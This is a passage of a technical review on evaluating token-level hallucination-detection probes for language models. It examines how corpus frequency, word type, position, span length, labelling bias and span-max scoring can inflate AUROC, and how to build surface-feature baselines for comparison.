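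In several of the examples that Zhang and colleagues print, the model produced no answer, only "Q:", the marker that opened each question in its prompt. That string is very frequent in the training data and is never a correct answer. A simple decision tree isolated 57 such failures by their frequency score. It is unclear how much of the reversal would remain without them, and a large current model rarely fails in this way.

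The average log-probability of the answer predicted errors better than any count. Adding counts to it raised a small decision tree's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, using test sets where half the answers were hallucinated. On NQ-Open, which contains questions people had typed into a search engine, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 72.7%. But a plain threshold on log-probability already reached 64.2% there, and results varied so much between random splits that the size of the gain is uncertain. Some of the gain may again come from recognising broken answers.

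In the dataset with passages, an answer's frequency in the corpus strongly predicted correctness when answers had to match the reference exactly, but noticeably less so under the more lenient rule. Short answers are more likely both to match exactly and to occur often in a corpus, so length may explain part of the apparent effect of frequency.

The better performance of log-probability suggests that a probe is more likely to detect how improbable the model finds a token than how rare the token is in the corpus. A hidden state in the later layers largely determines the model's next-token probabilities, so a linear probe can probably recover the model's uncertainty fairly directly. It can recover corpus counts only to the extent that training left some trace of them. The probe of Obeso and colleagues did much better than token entropy, so it is unlikely to rely on uncertainty alone, but a combination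 of uncertainty and word type is a more plausible explanation of its performance.

### Error rates by type of word

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduces HalluEntity, a dataset built from 157 ChatGPT-written biographies for which *FActScore* had already labelled the atomic facts. GPT-4o matched each label to the words it applied to, and the team checked the results by hand. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", for example, the date was correct but the place was wrong. Of the dataset's 18,785 entities, 15% are hallucinated. An entity here is any meaningful unit, including phrases such as "strategic thinking", and neutral words such as "he" count as correct.

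The team then calculated how often words of each type belong to a hallucinated entity:

| Type of word | Share of all words | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 4.4% | 36.2% |
| Nouns | 17.5% | 33.6% |
| Proper nouns | 18.3% | 30.9% |
| Adjectives | 7.1% | 28.9% |
| Prepositions and similar words | 15.1% | 11.7% |

These rates are per word, whereas the 15% figure is per entity. The five types in the table alone imply that at least 17% of all words are hallucinated, so hallucinated entities must be longer on average than correct ones. This gives a detector another surface feature to exploit.

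Numbers have the highest error rate, but the first four types differ little. A detector that ranked words of these types only by their type's error rate would have an AUROC of about 0.53. Adding the prepositions raises it to 0.61, because they are plentiful and usually correct. How useful word type is as a clue therefore depends heavily on which words an evaluation includes. Obeso and colleagues scored only names, dates, figures and citations, which leaves out the easy contrast with prepositions.

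Person names are an exception, with a rate of 13.4%. Yeh and colleagues think this is because the prompt supplied the subject's name. A biography repeats that name many times, and copying it takes little knowledge. The low rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a model recalls names it wasn't given, such as those of a teacher or a spouse.

Word type is also correlated with a word's position in its sentence. The hallucination rate was 9% among the first six words of a sentence, 25% in the middle and 36% among the last six. English sentences tend to open with something already mentioned, often the subject's name or a pronoun, and to end with new information, often a year or a town. We therefore cannot tell from the table whether numbers are error-prone in themselves or because they often appear where a sentence gives new information.

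The same study tested five uncertainty scores on these entities, using Llama3-8B to compute them. Likelihood, based on the probability of each token, reached an AUROC of only 0.57. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, so Llama3-8B's probabilities may reveal less about the errors than ChatGPT's own would. The best score, Focus, reached 0.78. It sets the score of every word outside a list of keywords to zero, adjusts each probability for how common the word is across a million documents, and carries uncertainty forward from earlier words. The keyword list and the frequency adjustment use surface features, and they may account for a good part of Focus's advantage.

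In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also used *FActScore* data to see which types of entity are often wrong, so that they could plant realistic errors in HaluText, the factual-passage part of their detection benchmark. They used a language tool to mark the people, dates, numbers and other entities in each atomic fact, then calculated the share of each type that appeared in false facts. That share was particularly high for numbers and dates, and notable for people and man-made objects.

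This method counts every entity in a false statement as hallucinated. If the atomic fact is "Edith Marlow published her monograph in 1974" and only the year is wrong, Edith Marlow still counts as hallucinated. Atomic facts usually repeat the subject, so the rule raises the rate for people in particular. That probably explains why people look more error-prone here than in HalluEntity, although both analyses start from *FActScore*. The high rate for numbers is more convincing because it appears under both rules.

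### Why numbers and dates stand out

Numbers are hard to guess from context. A model that knows someone worked at an observatory can infer that the person was probably an astronomer, but it can't infer the day of birth from the rest of the biography. It has to recall the specific date, even when the tokens in that date are common. The tokens in "21, 1848" are common, but by Zhang and colleagues' counts the sequence occurs only about 4,600 times in 1.3 trillion tokens, and those occurrences are spread across events on the 21st of any month that year.

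Giving a number also commits the writer to more detail. Suppose a model has learned that someone was born in the 1840s, but not the year. With the same information, it would always be right if it wrote "in the 1840s" but right only one time in ten if it guessed a year. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) builds a dataset around this distinction between being familiar with a person and knowing precise details. It orders dates from the exact day to the century and places from the city to the continent. A fair comparison of dates with places would match them on such a scale, since a birthday is a more specific claim than a country of birth.

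Some of the difference may come from how claims are checked. A wrong year directly contradicts the reference, whereas few sources could refute the adjective "influential". Dates are also better documented than places. In the same dataset of 1,640 prominent people, all but one have a usable birth date, but only 77% have a birthplace recorded to at least city level.

Incomplete checking can make error rates appear to differ between types of detail when the true rates are the same. If 30% of dates and 30% of places were wrong, and checkers caught 95% of the wrong dates but 70% of the wrong places, the measured rates would be 28.5% and 21%. A rule that marks anything without a supporting source as false would instead raise the measured rate for poorly documented places. In both cases, a probe trained on the labels would learn patterns in the labeling errors as well as in the model's mistakes.

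## Checking what span length, labels and scoring rules add

A probe learns to reproduce labels, and its AUROC measures how well it does so. If the labelling process is stricter with rare names than with common ones, or the scoring rule favours long spans, a probe can score well for reasons unrelated to truth. Researchers can check the labelled text and the scoring code for both effects before training a probe.

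### How the labels treat obscure claims

In the running example, which Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Anthropic's language model Claude 4 Sonnet labels every extracted span "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The team counts spans with either of the last two labels as hallucinated.

Claude's instructions are to be "skeptical and cautious about highly specific or obscure claims" and to choose "Insufficient Information" if it cannot confirm a claim from memory or from its sources. A true statement about a little-documented person can therefore get the same label as an invented one. In the botanist's biography, Eulalia Quispehuamán really was Edith Marlow's colleague. But if the only evidence is an expedition report that isn't online, her name would count as hallucinated, and a probe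 that flagged it because it is rare would be credited with a correct detection.

The rule is reasonable because a fabricated book or court case leaves no trace on the web, so missing evidence is often the best available sign of fabrication. But it also means that the label partly measures how well documented a fact is. One could test how much this matters by recomputing the AUROC without the "Insufficient Information" spans. A large drop would suggest a problem but not prove one, because the omitted spans also include real fabrications that the probe may have detected for good reasons.

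In one of several label audits, Obeso and colleagues had a person check 50 randomly chosen spans without seeing Claude's labels. The person's judgments matched Claude's labels on 84% of the spans. With so few spans, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 92%, and the eight or so disagreements are too few to show whether labels are worse for rare names than for common ones.

For a larger audit, the team had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages as dialogue and then plant errors in known places. The procedure found 729 of 904 planted errors, a recall of 80.6%. It also flagged 15.8% of the spans it extracted from unaltered text. It correctly labelled every extracted span that overlapped a planted error, so it missed the other 175 errors only because it failed to extract them. An evaluation that scores only extracted spans therefore omits the missed errors but still counts wrongly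 flagged true spans as "hallucinations".

Those false flags can make up a large share of the hallucinated class. Suppose Claude extracts 1,000 spans, of which 200 are wrong, and flags all 200. At the audited rate, it would also flag 126 of the 800 correct spans, so 39% of the 326 spans labelled hallucinated would be correct. The real share could be higher, since facts from Wikipedia are easier to verify than most. It could also be lower, because the rewriting may have introduced errors that the audit would count as false flags.

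If the labelling procedure wrongly flags rare names more often than common ones, a detector can score above chance by detecting rarity alone. Suppose half of all names are rare, and 20% of the names in each half are wrong, so rarity has no relation to truth. If the procedure wrongly flags 5% of the correct common names and 26.6% of the correct rare ones, the overall rate matches the audited 15.8%. A detector that flags every rare name would then reach an AUROC of 0.60, entirely because of labelling errors. Nobody has measured whether false flags are more common among rare names, but a person could find out by checking a hundred correct names in each half.

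The team also had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, label 224 of the answers. With its labels, the probes' AUROC rose from 0.910 to 0.923 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.933 to 0.941 for Llama-3.3-70B, so the results clearly do not depend on the quirks of one annotating model. But two models from the same developer could easily both be too quick to label obscure claims as hallucinations, especially if they work from the same instructions, so their agreement is weak evidence on whether the labels are biased against rare names.

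For TriviaQA, the team sampled five answers to each short question and kept only the questions the model answered correctly all five times or incorrectly all five times. This gives cleaner labels but removes the borderline cases. On the remaining questions, the linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUROC of 0.95 and token entropy reached 0.84, compared with 0.71 for token entropy on LongFact. Some of the improvement in token entropy's score may come from the filter, although TriviaQA's short questions also differ from LongFact's long answers in other ways.

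### When scores and labels share a bias

Whether labelling errors help or hurt a detector depends on whether they are related to its scores. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove this for AUROC. Let a be the share of items labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of items labelled hallucinated that really are hallucinated. If, among items with the same true status, labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, their formula simplifies to

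measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

Random label errors therefore pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. But if the labels wrongly mark items as hallucinated and a detector scores those same items highly, its measured AUROC is too high, and it can rank above a better detector.

Length can cause this kind of shared error. Suppose the reference answer to "When did Marlow publish her monograph?" is "1968". A common way to label answers is ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference. "In 1968" gets a ROUGE-L F1 score of 0.67, while "She published it in 1968" gets 0.33, because four of its five words are not in the reference. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the second answer is labelled wrong even though it is correct.

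Now suppose the detector multiplies the probabilities of the words, and the model gave each word a probability of 0.9. The short answer gets 0.81 and the long one 0.59, so the detector assigns lower confidence to the long answer. This matches the label only because both the label and the detector penalise length.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight ways of scoring uncertainty against seven ways of labelling answers, using four sets of questions and four models of about 7 billion parameters. Detectors that used only the length of the answer did about as well as serious methods when the labels came from word overlap or similarity between text embeddings, but came last when another language model judged the answers. Human ratings of 450 answers agreed best with the language-model judges. The labelling rule considerably changed the ranking of trained probes too, not just that of simple probability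 scores.

Obeso and colleagues get their labels from a language model with web search, which should avoid the word-overlap problem. But Santilli and colleagues stress that any factor affecting both the model's uncertainty and the labels can distort the result, and mention rare words as a likely example. An unusual word can raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce the overlap with a reference answer. In long answers without a reference, failed searches could have the same effect, because an obscure name may be both unfamiliar to the model and hard to find online.

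The formula lets us check the running example for this. If a fifth of the extracted spans are wrong and the audited error rates hold, then a is 1 and b is 0.61. Even a perfect detector would then have a measured AUROC of only 0.81, but the linear probe reached 0.87. At least one of the assumptions must be wrong for LongFact. The probe may give high scores to the same true names that Claude wrongly flags, as expected if both respond to rarity. False flags may also be less common in LongFact than in the audit.

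A third possibility is that more of the spans are wrong. For a perfect detector to reach 0.87 with random label errors, roughly 30% of the spans would have to be wrong, and about two-fifths would carry the hallucinated label. Obeso and colleagues have released their data, so anyone can count the labels. If well under two-fifths of the spans carry that label, at least one of two assumptions is false: that the audited rate of false flags is correct, or that the labelling errors are random.

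### How the highest-scoring token favours long spans

Length also matters within answers, because annotators have to decide where a false span begins and ends. Among all spans extracted from Llama-3.1-8B's answers to LongFact++, a larger set of similar prompts, the median length is 5 tokens and the 90th percentile is 13. The instructions are to mark the shortest span that contains the name or figure. But some errors are in how real things are related, and annotators tend to label a whole phrase in those cases. Obeso and colleagues give the example "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". The senator and the Senate are both real, so no shorter span contains the error.

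Other datasets draw span boundaries differently. Under the rubric for errors in mathematical solutions in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), human annotators must mark the smallest run of text containing the error. Stricter instructions may reduce the difference in length between true and false spans, but they cannot remove it if false statements of relations need more words.

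Obeso and colleagues do not report lengths separately for true and false spans. Their account of relational errors suggests that hallucinated spans are longer on average, as they are in HalluEntity's biographies. Some true spans are also long, since a journal reference with volume and page numbers takes many tokens whether or not it is correct.

Scoring each span by its highest-scoring token, the span-max rule, favours long spans even when the token scores contain no information. Suppose a hallucinated span has m tokens and a correct span has n, and every token gets an independent random score from the same distribution. The highest of the m + n scores is equally likely to belong to any of the tokens. It therefore lies in the hallucinated span with probability

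m / (m + n).

For a hallucinated span of 13 tokens and a correct one of 5, this is 13/18, or 0.72. So a random number generator would match the AUROC of token entropy on LongFact if all hallucinated spans had 13 tokens and all correct ones had 5.

Real lengths overlap much more, so the effect on a whole dataset is smaller. Suppose 20% of hallucinated spans and 5% of correct spans have 13 tokens, and the rest have 5. Averaging m/(m + n) over all pairs gives 0.53. In a more extreme case, a fifth of all spans are hallucinated, half of those have 13 tokens, and every other span has 5. The average is then 0.61.

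The scoring rule also affects recall. With random scores, span-max has a recall of 1 − 0.9^(m/n) at a false positive rate of 10%, which is 0.24 for spans of m = 13 and n = 5 tokens. The table compares this with two other rules, again for independent random scores, assumed to be normally distributed.

| Score of the span | AUROC | Recall at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Highest token | 0.72 | 0.24 |
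| Mean of all tokens | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| First token | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Scoring a span by the mean of its token scores removes the effect of length on AUROC but creates an opposite effect on recall. The mean of 13 random scores varies less than the mean of 5, so long spans rarely reach a threshold set on short ones. Only scoring by the first token gives chance performance on both measures, because that token's score does not depend on how many tokens follow.

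These calculations overstate the effect of span length because they assume that token scores are independent. Neighbouring hidden states share most of their context, so a probe often gives similar scores to all the tokens of a name. If the scores within a span were identical, extra tokens would not raise the maximum, and the AUROC would be 0.5. For normally distributed scores and spans of 13 and 5 tokens, the AUROC falls from 0.72 to about 0.62 if scores in the same span have a correlation of 0.5, and to about 0.55 if the correlation is 0.9.

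Labels encourage such correlations. *CORTEX* (2026), which describes another token-level detector, points out that human annotators mark whole spans, so neighbouring tokens usually share a label. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) measured this in RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents. The probability that a token is hallucinated is 0.902 if the previous token is hallucinated and 0.006 if the previous token is correct. Training on such labels rewards a probe for scores that change slowly from token to token.

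Researchers can measure the remaining effect by running the usual evaluation on random token scores that are as correlated within spans as the probe's scores. Any AUROC above 0.5 comes from span length and the scoring rule. Obeso and colleagues also applied span-max to token entropy and perplexity, and both scored much lower than the probe. The rule alone is therefore unlikely to explain the probe's advantage, although it would help the probe more than these baselines if the probe's scores varied more within spans.

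Switching to the mean would avoid the AUROC effect, but it can hide real evidence. In a false span such as "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong. If a probe scores the token for those digits 0.9 and each of the four other tokens 0.1, the mean is 0.26. If the annotator had marked only the year, and the year had two tokens, the mean would be 0.50. The same error would get a lower score just because the annotator marked a longer span.

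*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) trained detectors with a single label for each LongFact answer. Taking the maximum of each learned feature over all tokens gave the highest average AUROC in all six conditions. For Mistral-Nemo, the lead over averaging grew from 8.1 points at a 256-token limit to 12.1 points at a 1,024-token limit. Averaging over a long answer probably dilutes the signal from a few false tokens. But longer answers also give more chances for a high maximum, and the two settings differ in prompts and error rates, so length may not have caused the larger lead.

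The maximum can also do worse. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted probes to the last token of each text and then compared ways of scoring the text. In all six comparisons, scoring every token and keeping the highest score was worse than scoring only the last token, and it lowered AUROC by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. Because the probes were trained only on last tokens, the result mainly shows that a probe needs training on the kind of tokens it will score. Obeso and colleagues do train on every token, and their loss function includes the maximum.

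Length could have a larger effect in the team's test on mathematics problems. The solutions have no entities to extract, so the team scored each solution by its highest token score. If wrong solutions had 600 tokens and right ones 400, independent random token scores would give an AUROC of 0.60. Correlation between neighbouring tokens' scores reduces this effect less than it does within a name, because tokens hundreds of words apart have much less in common. The linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.86 for Llama-3.3-70B, which the team considers evidence that it detects more than fabricated entities. That evidence would be stronger if the right and wrong solutions had the same length.

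### How training on the maximum changes what a probe learns

The probe's training loss also uses the highest-scoring token. With BCE for binary cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a wrong probability, the loss is

(1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max of pᵢ in span s).

Here pᵢ is the probe's score for token i, yᵢ is its label, and yₛ is the label of span s. BCE is −log p for a hallucinated item and −log(1 − p) for a correct one. The first sum covers every token of the answer, and the second covers only the extracted spans. As ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, the emphasis shifts from single tokens to spans.

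The false span in the earlier example has five tokens, four scored 0.1 and one scored 0.9. The token-by-token penalty is about 9.3, mostly from the four low scores, even though those tokens may contain nothing false. The span penalty is only 0.1, because a false span needs only one high score. If the same span were correct, the span penalty would be 2.3, and training would push the high score down. The probe therefore learns to give a false span at least one high score and to keep every score in a true span low.

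This is a sensible response to labels that cover more text than the actual error, but it also lets the probe learn length. If hallucinated spans tend to be longer, a token deep inside a long phrase is more likely to belong to one, and the hidden state may well represent how far into the phrase the token is. If the probe's score rises with each token of a phrase, longer spans will get higher maximum scores. This effect doesn't depend on chance, so correlation between tokens doesn't weaken it. Averaging wouldn't remove it either, because the later tokens also raise the mean.

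Scoring only the first token removes most of the advantage a probe can get from span length. If a probe's AUROC falls sharply under that rule, it may have relied on length, or it may have needed the rest of the name. Scoring the last token helps to distinguish the two, but only among spans of equal length. In that comparison, a probe that tracks length loses its advantage, while one that uses the completed name keeps it.

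### Counting ordinary words as correct

Most tokens in an answer are outside the extracted spans. Obeso and colleagues call these background tokens and label them as not hallucinated. Including them in an evaluation can make a detector look excellent even if it cannot distinguish true spans from false ones.

Suppose 5% of tokens belong to hallucinated entities, 15% to correct entities and 80% to other text. A detector gives every entity token a score of 1 and every other token a score of 0. Compared with a random non-hallucinated token, a hallucinated one wins whenever the other token is background, which happens in 80 of 95 cases. In the remaining 15 cases the two scores are tied, which counts half:

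AUROC = 80/95 + ½ × 15/95 = 0.92.

If ties were broken at random, this detector would also have a recall of 0.63 at a false positive rate of 10%. But three-quarters of the tokens it flags are not hallucinated, and its AUROC among entity tokens is exactly 0.5.

Token-level AUROC is also a poor measure of improvement. In this example, it equals 0.84 times the AUROC against background tokens plus 0.16 times the AUROC against correct entity tokens. Raising the second AUROC from 0.5 to 0.87 would be a very large gain in telling true names from false ones, but it would lift the total only from 0.92 to 0.98.

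Obeso and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring only entities, so the ability to recognise an entity cannot explain their AUROC of 0.87. That ability can still influence what the probe learns. In the first part of the loss, they give each entity token ten times the weight of a background token. With the proportions above, this lowers the background's share of the weight on non-hallucinated tokens from 84% to 35%. The loss then depends much more on separating true entities from false ones, although recognising entities in general still reduces it somewhat.

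The weighting also reduces the effect of errors that the labelling procedure missed, because they count as background. By the end of training, ω is 1 and the loss ignores background tokens. Scoring entities alone therefore cannot measure how often the probe would raise false alarms on ordinary text. Someone who runs the probe on a new answer needs to know that rate too, because nobody has extracted the entities in advance.

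### The first token of a hallucinated span

The effect of background tokens also complicates a finding about which tokens in a hallucinated span are easiest to detect. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) recomputed the token probabilities of four open models for their answers in RAGTruth. They grouped hallucinated tokens by position in the span and compared each group with all non-hallucinated tokens. Entropy reached an AUROC of nearly 0.8 for first tokens, but only slightly above 0.5 for later ones.

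The pattern was the same for the first, second and later hallucinated spans of an answer, so position in the output alone doesn't explain it. Within single answers, the pattern held on average but varied widely. The median span had six to eight tokens, so entropy gave almost no warning for most of a typical span.

A likely explanation is that a model has many options when it begins an invented name and few once it has started. After the first piece of a surname, the rest is almost determined, whether or not the person exists. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) therefore treats the start of a hallucinated span as a change point and studies how few tokens can pass before a detector raises an alarm.

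Because entropy is concentrated at the start, the maximum over a span will often be the entropy of its first token, while the mean dilutes that value with every later token. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) reports a similar pattern for short answers by Llama-3-8B, where the correlation between average confidence and correctness tended to weaken as the average included more tokens.

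But a model can be just as uncertain when it starts a correct name. In the earlier example, the model was very unsure of the first token of "Eulalia Quispehuamán" and nearly certain of the rest, which is the same pattern Snel and Oh found in hallucinations. Most of the non-hallucinated tokens in their comparison are ordinary words or later parts of names, which are easier to predict. They also examined correct text separately, but they grouped its tokens by distance from the start of the answer, not the start of a name.

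A fairer test would compare the first tokens of hallucinated names with the first tokens of correct ones. The LongFact results are partial evidence of how that test would turn out, because they compare entities only with other entities. Token entropy still reached 0.71 there, so some of the signal would probably remain in a fairer test, though the models and the type of text are different.

The same comparison would be informative for a trained probe. At the first token, the probe has no access to the full name or the length of the span. If its AUROC there is close to its span-max result, the rarity of the complete name and the number of tokens cannot explain most of its performance. The probe could still rely on the subject's obscurity or on position in the answer, since the hidden state can reflect both before the name begins.

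## Building a detector from surface features alone

Position, rarity, word type and span length each predict errors only modestly in text. But a probe can use all of them at once, so it has to outperform a detector that also uses all of them. Researchers build this baseline by training a simple classifier on the surface features of each span, with the same labels as the probe, and testing it on the probe's test spans. Its AUROC estimates how well a detector can do without hidden states or evidence about truth.

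### Choosing the features

For long answers like those in the running example, reasonable features include a span's absolute and relative position, its length in tokens, the logarithm of its frequency in a reference corpus, a flag for numbers and dates, and its entity type. Frequencies range from a few occurrences to hundreds of millions, and taking the logarithm keeps the largest values from dominating. The frequency of the answer's subject is also a useful feature, since a hidden state can reflect that the subject is obscure.

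Some measures computed from text do not belong in the surface-feature baseline because they are evidence about truth. For example, counting the documents that mention both Edith Marlow and 1974 is a crude way of checking whether she did something that year. Word overlap between a summary and its source is also evidence about truth. If the baseline includes such measures, a probe that only matches the baseline's performance may still be detecting false statements. The model's own token probabilities are a different kind of evidence, and token entropy already serves as a separate baseline for them.

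Relative position depends on the final length, which a probe running during generation doesn't know, so using it gives the baseline an advantage over such a probe. Fitting the baseline with and without relative position shows how large that advantage is.

### Fitting and testing the baseline

Logistic regression on these features has the same form as a linear probe, with about ten inputs instead of several thousand. Suppose that training produced this formula:

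log odds(false) = −1.5 + 0.8 × relative position − 0.15 × log₁₀(1 + frequency) + 0.6 if the span is a number.

Suppose also that "London" and "1974" each occur 100 million times in the corpus, "David Wilson" 100,000 times and "Eulalia Quispehuamán" 30 times. With the positions given earlier, the estimated chance of error is 7% for London, 13% for David Wilson, 21% for 1974 and 25% for Eulalia Quispehuamán. The two false spans, David Wilson and 1974, score above London but below Eulalia Quispehuamán, which is also correct. The AUROC on these four spans is therefore 0.5, though the same formula could do better on thousands of real spans.

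Researchers should also fit a small nonlinear model, such as a set of decision trees, because the error rate may not rise or fall steadily with a feature. In the GPT-4o biographies, precision dropped after the first sentence and then stayed roughly level. Logistic regression can't fit that shape unless someone adds a term for it by hand, and a baseline that misses such patterns makes the probe look better than it is. In Itkin's experiments on RAGTruth, replacing logistic regression with a small neural network that had the same 33 inputs raised the AUROC from 0.730 to 0.765.

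All spans from one prompt must go into either the training set or the test set. Dividing a span's absolute position by its relative position gives the length of the answer, which can be nearly enough to identify it. Suppose one answer has 412 tokens, with 30 of its spans in the training set and 10 in the test set. A nonlinear model could learn that spans from 412-token answers are usually false, a pattern specific to that one answer. Prompts about the same subject should also stay in the same set for this reason.

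The baseline also has to use the same test spans, labels and metrics as the probe, including recall at a 10% false positive rate. If it scores tokens instead of whole spans, each span's score has to be the maximum of its token scores, as it is for the probe, because taking the maximum can by itself favour long spans.

### Comparing three detectors

A third detector, also a small classifier, combines the surface features with the probe's score. Researchers should fit it on answers the probe did not train on, because the probe's scores are misleadingly accurate on its own training data. The table shows four hypothetical outcomes.

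| Surface only | Probe only | Combined | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | The probe adds almost nothing to the surface features |
| 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.84 | The probe has different evidence of similar strength |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.87 | The probe's score already contains what the surface features offer, and more |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.91 | The probe has strong evidence and makes no use of the surface features |

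The gap between the combined detector and the surface-only detector is the most useful because it measures what the probe adds to the surface features. The gap between the combined detector and the probe measures what the surface features add to the probe. The gap between the probe and the surface-only detector is the easiest to compute, but it can mislead. It is 0.01 in both of the first two rows, although the probe is redundant in one and valuable in the other.

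The combined values in the second and fourth rows assume that the two sources of evidence are independent and normally distributed. Let z(A) be the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability A. Then

z(combined)² = z(surface)² + z(other evidence)².

Subtracting z² values also gives a rough estimate of how well a probe's other evidence would perform alone. If a probe with an AUROC of 0.87 made full use of surface features that score 0.75 on their own, its other evidence would have z² = 1.269 − 0.455 = 0.814, or an AUROC of 0.82. If the surface features scored 0.85, the other evidence would have an AUROC of only 0.67. A baseline of 0.75 is therefore less damaging to a probe than it looks, but a baseline close to the probe's own score is a serious problem.

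With a few hundred answers, any of these gaps could be noise, so each one needs a confidence interval computed by resampling whole prompts.

### What length alone achieves

The simplest surface-only detector uses just an answer's length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests it on three sets of short questions. Two models answered after seeing five example answers, and another language model judged their answers. The table gives the average AUROC for some of the detectors. Eigenscore measures how spread out the hidden states of several sampled answers are.

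| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of the ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |

The length of a single answer works about as well as Eigenscore for Mistral but clearly worse for Llama. The other two length measures do better in some cases, but they are not purely surface features. They require ten samples, and wide variation in answer length probably reflects the model's uncertainty.

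The paper also reports that Eigenscore's correlation with length is 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and suggests that the method may primarily detect length. The correlation alone can't establish that. A detector that combined Eigenscore with length would show whether Eigenscore adds anything beyond length, but the paper tests neither this nor trained probes.

Santilli and colleagues found that length-only detectors came last when a language model judged the answers, so the two studies disagree. One possible reason is that *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations. A refusal usually takes a sentence or more, while a correct answer to a trivia question may take two words, so a length-only detector could partly be detecting refusals.

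Length appears to predict hallucination even better in medicine. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays. For each image, every model generated a description, an answer about whether one particular finding was present, and possible diagnoses. An answer counted as hallucinated if it added a finding or left one out. Logistic regression on length alone reached an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's stated confidence, question type and case complexity raised it only to 0.858, and Wang and Li conclude that length captures most of the predictable risk.

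Their other figures suggest a different interpretation, that length may mostly indicate which question the model was answering. Yes-or-no answers are much shorter than the others and were hallucinated less often. Averaged over the six models, the hallucination rate was 33% for yes-or-no answers, 87% for descriptions and 95% for diagnoses. A detector based only on which question was asked would therefore have an AUROC of 0.84.

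The AUROC of length within each type of question fits this interpretation. It was 0.79 for diagnoses, 0.65 for descriptions and 0.45 for yes-or-no questions. For diagnoses, knowing only whether an answer came from BiomedCLIP, one of the six systems, would give an AUROC almost as high, 0.77. BiomedCLIP only matches images to a list of findings, so its output is very short, and it hallucinated in 79% of its diagnoses, while the other five systems did so in 97% to 99%.

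Wang and Li also report an AUROC of 0.782 for length across all models. Logistic regression on one feature preserves the ranking by that feature, so the 0.843 probably comes from a different subset of answers, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

None of these results carries over directly to spans. A longer answer contains more claims, so it has more chances for an error, and one error makes the whole answer count as hallucinated. But all the spans in an answer share the same answer length, so answer length cannot help a detector tell which of them are hallucinated.

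### Text features in summaries and other source-based answers

Itkin's detector for RAGTruth comes closer to the task of a token-level probe. For each word of an answer, it computes 20 features from the text. Another 13 come from two outside models, one that checks whether the source supports the sentence and one that estimates how predictable each word is. The table shows the AUROC with and without these 13. The recurrent network reads the whole sequence of features in both directions.

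| Classifier | 20 text features | All 33 features |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.702 | 0.730 |
| Recurrent network | 0.832 | 0.845 |

The 20 text features account for nearly all of the recurrent network's performance, but they are not a surface-only baseline, because eleven of them depend on whether the answer's words also occur in the source. A name that doesn't appear in the source is likely to be unsupported, so these eleven features are evidence of whether the source supports the answer, which is what RAGTruth means by truth. The other nine include word length, capitalisation, a number flag and several measures of position. Refitting the detector with only those nine would give a surface-only score, which the paper does not report.

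The choice of classifier matters more here than the 13 extra features. Logistic regression scores each word from its own features and some running averages, while the recurrent network can also use the features of neighbouring words. A probe can also use the preceding text, but not the words that follow. A network that read only forwards reached 0.802 with all 33 features, compared with 0.840 for one that read in both directions, both averaged over ten training runs. The forward-only network would be the fairest baseline for a probe that works during generation.

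Itkin also trained detectors on the hidden states of two of the models that had written the answers, testing each on its own answers. This is one of the few comparisons of text features, hidden states and both together:

| Detector | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.543 | 0.574 |
| Recurrent network on hidden states | 0.637 | 0.631 |
| Recurrent network on the 33 features | 0.770 | 0.833 |
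| Recurrent network on both | 0.748 | 0.793 |

Itkin concludes that the hidden states do not reliably encode whether the model is hallucinating. But adding 16,384 hidden-state values to the detector's 33 features lowered its score from 0.833 to 0.793, which is a reason to doubt the training. A well-fitted detector would give unhelpful inputs little or no weight, so it should do no worse with them. The network probably overfitted, and giving it the probe's single score instead of all the hidden-state values would largely avoid this problem. The same paper lists a published detector that uses another model's activations and reaches 0.836 on RAGTruth, so internal states seem to contain useful information about these errors.

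### Benchmarks that give the answer away

A surface-only baseline is particularly important when a benchmark supplies the answers. HaluEval, for example, pairs correct answers with false ones that a language model was prompted to write. The two kinds may differ in length, wording or punctuation, and a probe can learn these differences without any information about truth. According to *The Illusion of Progress*, the hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer.

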